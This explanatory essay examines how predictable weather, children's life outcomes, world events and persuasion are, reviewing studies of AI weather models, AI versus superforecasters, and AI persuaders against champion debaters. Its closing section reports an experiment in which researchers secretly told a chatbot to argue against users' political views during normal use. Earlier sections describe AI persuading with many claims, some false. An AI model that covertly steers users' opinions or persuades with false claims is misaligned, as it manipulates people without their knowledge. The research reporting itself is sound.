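The traditional limit for forecasting the weather of a particular day is about two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) traces this limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others. Charney's panel extrapolated from a University of California, Los Angeles, model in which errors doubled in five days. Three doublings take 15 days and multiply an error by eight. Other estimates from the same decade were longer. Some runs in Charney's report kept a trace of predictability for 19 to 29 days, depending on the kind of error the panel introduced, and Lorenz suggested perhaps three weeks. Shen and colleagues compare the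 two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both are reasonable extrapolations rather than laws of physics.

Better models have since produced similar results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divided the globe into cells about 9 kilometres wide. For each of six starting dates, they ran two sets of ten forecasts. The starting states differed by as much as real measurement errors in one set and by a tenth of that in the other. Even with the smaller differences, forecasts for 15 days ahead had almost nothing in common. One of these forecasts, for early January 2016, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe, where a cold spell actually hit, and extreme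 cold across most of the United States.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that weather forecasts were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier. They found that a tenfold reduction in the error in the initial conditions would add up to five days, which is consistent with errors doubling about every 36 hours. By this estimate, the useful range of forecasts was already two-thirds of its limit of about 15 days.

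### Thirty days, with the outcome known

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned to predict the next six hours of weather from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point. Vonich and Hakim took dates in 2020 and went through these steps for each:

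1. They ran GraphCast forward two days from the reanalysis.
2. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. They calculated how a slight change to each starting value would alter the error, and shifted all the values in the direction that reduced it.
4. After many repetitions they extended the forecast by three days and continued, up to 14 days for most dates and 32 days for some.

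Adjusting the starting conditions cut the error at day 10 by an average of 86% across 732 starting times, and by at least 77% every time. In the 61 cases where the adjustments were fitted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the atmosphere could plausibly have been in each adjusted state.

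But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. On the first day, a forecaster knows only that the true state lies somewhere within the measurement error. That range includes a vast number of possible states, which lead to completely different weather by the third week. Vonich and Hakim picked one using the weather of the following weeks. Most of each adjustment they made to a starting state was specific to its date. When they added only the average adjustment to every starting state, which a forecaster could do in advance, the error over 30 days fell by just 1–2%.

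The result could still show that a good enough starting state exists. If small, unmeasured disturbances always ruined forecasts within two weeks, a forecast from any starting state would be unlikely to follow the real weather for a month. This argument assumes that the adjustments corrected the starting state, but they might instead have offset GraphCast's own errors. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the day 4 error by 62% in GraphCast and by 21% in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted values, which explains part of the difference, but much of the gain seems to be specific to GraphCast.

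Their own follow-up weakens the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast, again fitting each forecast to the known outcome. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Allowing a different change to the model for each day raised the reduction to 87%. Because changing the model works about as well as changing the starting state, a close fit doesn't show that the error came from the starting state. They then kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. These changes improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, which suggests that some of the original correction was real. They write that they are now less sure that the 30-day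 result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate genuine correction from overfitting.

### A model without butterflies

GraphCast may fail to reveal the limit for another reason. When researchers run AI weather models from two almost identical starting states, the difference between the forecasts grows steadily, without the rapid early growth that small-scale motions should cause. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four newer AI models with ECMWF's physical model, from one starting date, and found that the AI models also had difficulty reproducing this early growth.

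Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the cause is the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's equations for a toy atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models of the same design trained on complete data showed something like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers think a model trained on coarse data learns the average influence of the small motions but not their fast-growing errors.

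This helps AI models forecast next week's weather, but a model that lacks the process thought to limit prediction is poorly suited to measuring that limit. Vonich and Hakim's first study suggested instead that small-scale errors may hardly affect large weather systems in the real atmosphere either, in which case the AI models are missing nothing important. Their best evidence was the 30-day fit, which they now trust less. The best estimate of how far ahead a particular day's weather can be predicted is therefore still two to three weeks, though it comes from physical models and not from a proof.

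### AI weather forecasts in 2026

Today's AI models learn to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that learning from past weather alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. That estimate applies only to a method that looks for a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks don't need such a match, because they learn general rules for how weather changes.

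ECMWF now runs AI models alongside its physical model, and uses both to produce *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that show how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF found that the first version of its AI ensemble had errors up to 25% lower than those of the physical ensemble. The gains were clearest in the upper air, but the AI ensemble did worse on temperatures higher still, at the 100-hectopascal level. If errors double every two days, as in the example above, 25% less error extends the forecast range by about 20 hours. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced a second version of the ensemble and a new version of its single AI forecast, which also beats the physical model on waves and snow cover. Chen and colleagues note that AI models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones. AI models remain weak on extremes that have no precedent in their training data.

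AI has made forecasts better, and with far less computation, but has not much extended how far ahead they reach. Beyond two weeks, forecasters stop predicting particular days and predict averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than normal. Slow influences like ocean temperature make this possible, and Lorenz accepted that anything tied to El Niño might be predictable more than a month ahead. Progress on these longer forecasts has been modest. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes some improvement at two weeks and less in weeks three and four. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model that trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate and roughly matched ECMWF's long-range system. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

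### Predicting one child's life

To estimate how predictable a human life is, researchers can ask many teams to predict the same outcomes from the same data and see how accurate the best predictions are. They can't run a twin experiment because they have no simulator for a human life.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested predictions of six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which followed thousands of American children born between 1998 and 2000. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams received thousands of variables about the children, their parents and their surroundings, collected up to age nine. They also received some of the families' results at age 15 and had to predict the results the organisers held back.

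One hundred and sixty teams entered, many using modern machine learning. The best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four variables. The size of the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used, so different methods tended to fail on the same children.

That is good evidence that a better algorithm would not have helped much with this dataset, but weaker evidence that the children's lives were unpredictable. Every team lacked the same information, so all of them would mispredict the outcome for a child whose life depended on something no interviewer had asked about. They also had the same few thousand families to learn from, and having so few examples for thousands of variables can limit every method.

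To explain the result, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), sorted the sources of error using the same formula as in the rain example. In their terms, irreducible error can be reduced only by changing the task, for instance by measuring more or predicting over a shorter period. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life be predicted using computer models?*, Ian Lundberg gives the example of a parent who dies after the data collection ends. Learning error arises when an algorithm picks up a false pattern, which happens easily with so many variables. Data on more people would reduce it.

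They conclude that people should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. That is reasonable, but the framework doesn't measure how much of the error in the Challenge was irreducible. Calculating that directly would require many families with identical answers to thousands of questions, and there are none. An indirect method is to train on more and more families, plot how the error falls, and estimate where it would level off, much as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss of language models. With only a few thousand families, though, the curve would be very short and the estimate uncertain.

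### Why weather forecasts improved so much more

Forecasters have improved weather prediction for decades by adding both computation and observations. Zhang and colleagues report that the average error in predicting an Atlantic hurricane's path five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than the two-day error had been in 1990. More computing power helped, but forecasts also depend on measurements of the current atmosphere, and satellites supplied much of the missing data, particularly over the Southern Hemisphere.

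The Challenge added computation but no new observations. Before satellites, a similar contest among meteorologists might well have ended the same way, with every team failing on the same storms because nobody had measurements from the open ocean. The plateau among the 160 teams therefore sets a rough ceiling for predictions from that survey, but it is little evidence of what richer records would allow.

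Still, there are good reasons to doubt that life forecasts will improve as weather forecasts have. Physicists know the equations that govern how the atmosphere changes, but nobody knows such equations for how a child's life develops. Weather forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, while the outcomes in the Challenge came six years after the last data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, suggests that this gap may be enough to explain the poor results. A meteorologist predicting the weather on a particular day six years ahead could do no better than the average for the season. With a gap of only a few weeks, a child's grades may be quite predictable.

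Larger and richer datasets could distinguish between these explanations. If predictions became much better with the same variables for millions of people, most of the error in the Challenge was learning error. If adding people helped little but adding new kinds of measurements helped a lot, the teams had lacked information. If neither helped, the outcomes probably depend on events that happen after the data end, and a more intelligent predictor would do little better than the four-variable regression.

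## Have AI systems passed the best human forecasters?

Nobody knows equations that govern elections, wars and interest rates, as they do for the weather. But many questions about these events are answered within weeks, much sooner than questions about how a child's life will turn out, so forecasters soon learn how well they did. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting such events about as well as the best people. This tie is hard to interpret because it could mean that both have nearly reached the limit of what can be predicted, or that AI systems are in the process of overtaking people.

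### Why the best possible score is not zero

As the rain example showed, even the best possible forecast has an average squared error, or Brier score, above zero when the outcome is uncertain. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of

$$0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21.$$

The lowest expected Brier score for an event with a true chance of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero only when the event is almost certain to happen or not to happen. A score of 0.21 is therefore the best achievable on some sets of questions and bad on others.

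Two forecasters with the same score may both be at the floor, or they may both lack the same information. Suppose 30 of 100 governments will fall within a year. Two forecasters give every government a 30% chance of falling, and both score 0.21. But half the governments have a hidden split in the cabinet, which raises their chance to 55%, and the rest have a chance of only 5%. Anyone who knew about the splits could expect to score 0.1475. The two forecasters are well calibrated and agree perfectly, but we can't tell from either fact how much they could improve.

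Something like this may have happened with forecasts about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2026. AI solved one in November. This miss could be chance, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

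The best-known claim that AI systems have matched the best human forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuous test that uses questions whose answers are not yet known.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events. A forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

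The people and the machines answered different questions. A group of 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single occasion in July 2024, while AI systems keep receiving new questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price, treating the price as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the superforecasters' result:

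$$0.0830 - 0.1003 = -0.0173$$

The first number is their Brier score on the 57 resolved market questions, and the second is the market's score on the same questions. A negative result means they did better than the market.

Since March 2026 the institute has published results as a *Brier Index*, which is $100(1-\sqrt{B})$ for an adjusted Brier score of $B$. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

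Harford points out that ordinary people and ordinary language models are both much closer to guesswork than to perfection. Even the best possible forecaster might not do much better. If every event had a true chance of either 11% or 89%, that forecaster would also score about 69.

### How the gap closed

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system listed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 0.085 | 0.117 | Brier score, all questions (lower is better) |
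| October 2025 | 0.085 | 0.102 | Brier score, all questions (lower is better) |
| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) |
| Autumn 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | Brier Index, all questions (higher is better) |

The first two AI scores belong to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of Grok 4.20. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, used that year of progress to project a tie in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The tie came slightly early, with AI systems matching the superforecasters on dataset questions in May and a system from the company Cassi passing them on market questions at the end of June.

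The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by almost five points between April and August, although their forecasts never changed. Dominus explains that the index depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far, and newer questions had been harder. The rescaling affects everyone, so it can't have caused the change in ranking, but it means index scores from different months aren't comparable.

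In July the institute tested whether the best systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is good evidence of a difference, but a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate. It can also result from too little data, and half of the superforecasters' score comes from those 57 market questions.

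### Is the human score too old, or too low?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the tie. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people worked mostly alone, although experiments have found that teams do better, and they hardly updated their forecasts. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question, while even Good Judgment's basic jobs use at least 16. AI developers have also since learned which data sources the questions come from.

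The institute accepts that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Until the results appear, the human forecasts in ForecastBench date from July 2024.

The comparison is also unfair to AI models. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares a single AI model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This objection matters less for Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

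The old forecasts also have one advantage for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools. The AI available in 2024 was much weaker, while a superforecaster in 2026 can consult a frontier model. The new round would be more useful if some participants worked without one.

### Are the machines copying the market?

Participants in ForecastBench see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

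Dominus tested how common this problem is, using more than 400,000 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries, since with so many, a few would look good by luck.

However, copying the market price can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6 on the index. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would earn 70.9 points, and even the fresher price from the due date would earn only 72.3. Cassi's system searches for information, makes its own forecasts and compares the result with the market. If the two disagree strongly, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues found that this last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, so Cassi benefits from seeing the price. Its higher score means that it also adds something of its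 own or has been lucky.

Luck is hard to rule out. When each lead over the market is tested alone, the p-value is 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two without correcting for multiple comparisons because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

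The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The objection therefore applies to both sides. The tie still holds, but it is less impressive because on half of the questions everyone started from the same good answer, and the test measured what they added to it.

If neither people nor machines can clearly beat the market, its error may already be near the floor. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which the forecasts of crowds and markets generally matched how often events happened. Forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, so those must have room for improvement. Elsewhere, the match is little evidence that forecasts are near the floor, since both forecasters in the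 example of the 100 governments were well calibrated too.

### Tests on past events

Some comparisons use *backtests*, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened without being told the outcome. Backtests give quick results but are easy to get wrong, because the model may have read about the event in training, or its search tool may return a page edited after the event. The research group Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids these problems because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models answer.

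The backtest that Good Judgment finds most useful came from the Financial Times, which tried to prevent such leaks. The test compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Superforecasters, by the same account, have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI.

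This is evidence that experienced people can sometimes see where a market is too cautious. But the Fed sets rates about eight times a year, so the test covers only a dozen or so decisions. Giving the correct outcome a probability of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for a decision by just 0.0064.

### Live contests on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the AI systems could not see the forecasts or the discussion. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares the combined forecast of the ten professionals with that of the ten best AI systems, which Metaculus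 selected by their results on other questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the machines' score is

$$100 \ln\frac{q_{\text{AI}}}{q_{\text{people}}},$$

where each $q$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the series so far:

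| Tournament | Machines' average score | Probability the machines gave to the outcome, compared with the people's |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

(The last column is a rough conversion, since some questions ask for a number or offer several options.)

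The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The margin of error for the spring is more informative. It ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which rules out a human lead close to the size of the one a year earlier. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that its professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, made that finding out of date.

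The best people may still have an edge as individuals. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. The AI systems could also consult public markets on some topics, and all the questions resolved within months. Even so, these tournaments are the best evidence of a tie, because both teams faced the same questions and the people could work together.

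The Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, gives similar but noisier evidence. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer contest. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Luck strongly affects rankings based on about fifty questions. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's systems was fortieth.

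Alexander now writes that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal the best people, but the evidence that they beat them comes from individual contests. A year ago, AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI forecasters are probably still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

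### What do trading profits prove?

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that two founders of AI forecasting companies had told him about large profits, and that he believes them. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The other said his was beating the stock market by 25%, with investments designed not to depend on whether the whole market rose or fell.

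Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, but a small forecasting edge can be enough. Suppose a trader finds contracts priced at 50% whose true chance is 55%, and bets a tenth of their money on each one. Ignoring fees, the money grows by an average of about 0.5% per bet, so it would take some 2,200 successive bets, or about ten a day for seven months. The trader's Brier score on those contracts would be 0.2475, against 0.25 for the market. Most forecasting tournaments would be too small to detect that difference.

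Profits on this scale are therefore fairly good evidence that a system can find some mispriced contracts, but weak evidence that it forecasts better than a superforecaster. The profits depend heavily on speed and stamina, since a person might need hours to find and analyse each opportunity, while a machine can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Easy opportunities are also limited. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again with his $2 million, the founder said his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi.

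The reported profits also reflect a selection effect, because founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it. And the profits are compatible with Dominus's finding that no system demonstrably beats the market, because a trader can bet on only the most promising questions. ForecastBench scores every question, and about half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

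### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A tie is consistent with that prediction, so it has not failed so far. AI's clearest lead is on ForecastBench's dataset questions, where 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard in July. But many of those questions are about prices and statistics, which were not the main subject of the prediction.

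But the tie doesn't confirm the prediction either, because AI systems that were about to overtake people would first have to draw level. Narayanan and Kapoor also never said how large a "meaningful" lead would be. One reasonable comparison is the six-point difference between ordinary people and superforecasters on the Brier Index. If an AI system led the superforecasters by even half that on the same geopolitical questions, it would be hard to call the lead trivial.

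Their supporting argument, that large amounts of calculation help little in forecasting, looks weaker than their prediction. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of systems that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and in every pair the one that reasoned more did better. De Neufville says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and gives the example of one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such information was already public, but a person rarely has time to collect all of it. So part of forecasting is limited by computation, at least up to the level of the best human forecasters.

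De Neufville also thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because some of their flaws should be easy to fix. For example, AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read. De Neufville expects other flaws, such as mistakes with probability, to be harder but probably not impossible to fix. Some further improvement is therefore likely, though it might be too small to matter.

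### Telling a ceiling from a crossing

The most direct sign of a ceiling would be scores that stop improving while newer models keep getting better at other things. The Metaculus series is too short to show this, and whether scores appear to have levelled off depends on the starting date. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the machines gained about two points a month, and at that rate they should have been about seven points ahead by the summer. They gained only one point, but mid-2025 was their worst result, so starting there makes the earlier gains look unusually fast. Measured from 2024, they had gained about half a point a month. At that rate they would have gained only two points by the summer, which is well within the noise. Two or three more tournaments with stronger models would make it much clearer whether scores have stopped improving, provided that the professionals don't simply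 adopt the machines' answers.

Disagreement between forecasters provides another test. If two forecasts are $f$ and $g$ and the outcome is $Y$, then the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{f+g}{2}-Y\right)^2 = \frac{(f-Y)^2+(g-Y)^2}{2} - \frac{(f-g)^2}{4}.$$

When two equally accurate forecasters disagree, their average is more accurate than either, so at least one of them can't have reached the lowest achievable error. If the machines and the professionals typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would lower the Brier score by 0.01, compared with only 0.0001 if they differ by two points. Close agreement would leave both explanations open, because people and machines that read the same news can lack the same information.

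Researchers can settle how much ignorance remains only in a world whose true probabilities are known. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with one such world, the civilisation-building strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can restart a saved game many times and count how often each outcome follows. They mainly want to test forecasts of cause and effect, but the same counts would give the exact floor on forecasting error for any question about the game. If people and machines tied well above that floor, a tie in the real world would be much weaker evidence that they had reached the limit of what can be predicted.

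## Were people already near the limit of persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected trained people to do about as well as AI at persuasion, but the evidence here is much more one-sided than in forecasting. In a large set of experiments from 2026, AI systems beat every group of human persuaders they faced, including world champion debaters. The limit on persuasion lies partly in the listener, since there must be some point beyond which a conversation won't move a person's opinion, whoever is arguing. The AI systems' wins show that even the champions had not reached that point.

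### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

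The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth, much as Tetlock picked superforecasters. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and each did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

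| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain any of them.

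Skill varied little among the experts. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately and allowed for luck, the best of 275 people in the first two experiments had an effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Someone who had seen only the human results could easily have mistaken 8 to 10 points for about the most that anyone's opinion would move in a quarter of an hour. The same mistake is possible wherever the best people all perform about equally well.

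The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is far larger than its margin of error. (Typing to strangers is also not how canvassers usually raise money.)

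### The AI that had to write slowly

The debaters might have lost because they didn't know the AI's methods. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. With the tool, they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

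Coaching raised the debaters' effect by about one point, an increase that could easily be chance, to 9.7 points, the best human result in any of the experiments. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.) So not knowing the right techniques seems to explain at most a modest part of the gap.

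The researchers also limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. In the first experiment, a debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI had to keep each message to about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending it. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one.

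The slowed AI still had all its knowledge and a frontier model's skill at choosing words. If its advantage had come from reading people better or reasoning better, it should have kept some of that advantage when limited to 55 words, but apparently it kept little. The debaters were about as good as the AI at using a short message, and they had lost because they couldn't send enough material.

The extra words were mostly factual claims, whether true or false. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants who talked to the slowed AI rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered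 less, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Either extra claims matter less when the messages are short, or the debaters were also doing something else well.

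### What the tie leaves open

The handicap changed both the length of the AI's messages and the delay before them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The handicap made the AI only as persuasive as a debater, but the experiment didn't give debaters a way to send 294 words at a time. A person who could do that might match the AI without its handicap, or might run out of relevant things to say.

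Typing speed may explain part of the human limit. A debater took 95 seconds to type 54 words, but could have said about 250 in that time at 160 words a minute, the usual speed of speech. An AI talking aloud would have to slow to roughly the same pace for its listener to follow. Speech wouldn't necessarily make people equal to the AI, though, because debaters would still have to think of the facts as fast as they spoke.

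Tools could also help. To keep out AI-written text, the chat platform disabled copying and pasting, and it also stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A team with a researcher and a file of prepared answers could have sent far more. Nobody has tried that, so the experiments don't establish a biological limit, but the speed limit clearly holds for jobs that people do by text, alone and in real time.

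The researchers also did not slow the AI in the donation experiment, where speed may matter less. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. As in earlier work, AI changed attitudes by providing information, but there was no sign that it changed behaviour in this way. The AI's success at raising money could therefore have a different cause from its success at changing opinions.

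### Do bigger models persuade better?

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains are slow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested models that spanned four orders of magnitude in training compute. Their best fit for the gain from raising compute from $C_1$ to $C_2$ was

$$1.59\,\log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

percentage points. A hundred times more compute would add about 3.2 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which differed only in the training that followed the main stage, were 3.5 points apart. Among models that companies had finished in their own ways, size had no reliable effect at all. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found clear differences between companies' models, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least.

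An earlier estimate shows the risk of inferring a ceiling from such curves. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) projected that the effect of single written messages from language models would level off at about 12 points. A year later, the *Levers* experiments found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The estimated effect of the best combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The issues and participants differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 2024 ceiling applied only to single written messages, and conversations could exceed it.

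### Limits on the listener's side

A persuader also needs someone who will listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

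The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument had a slight effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

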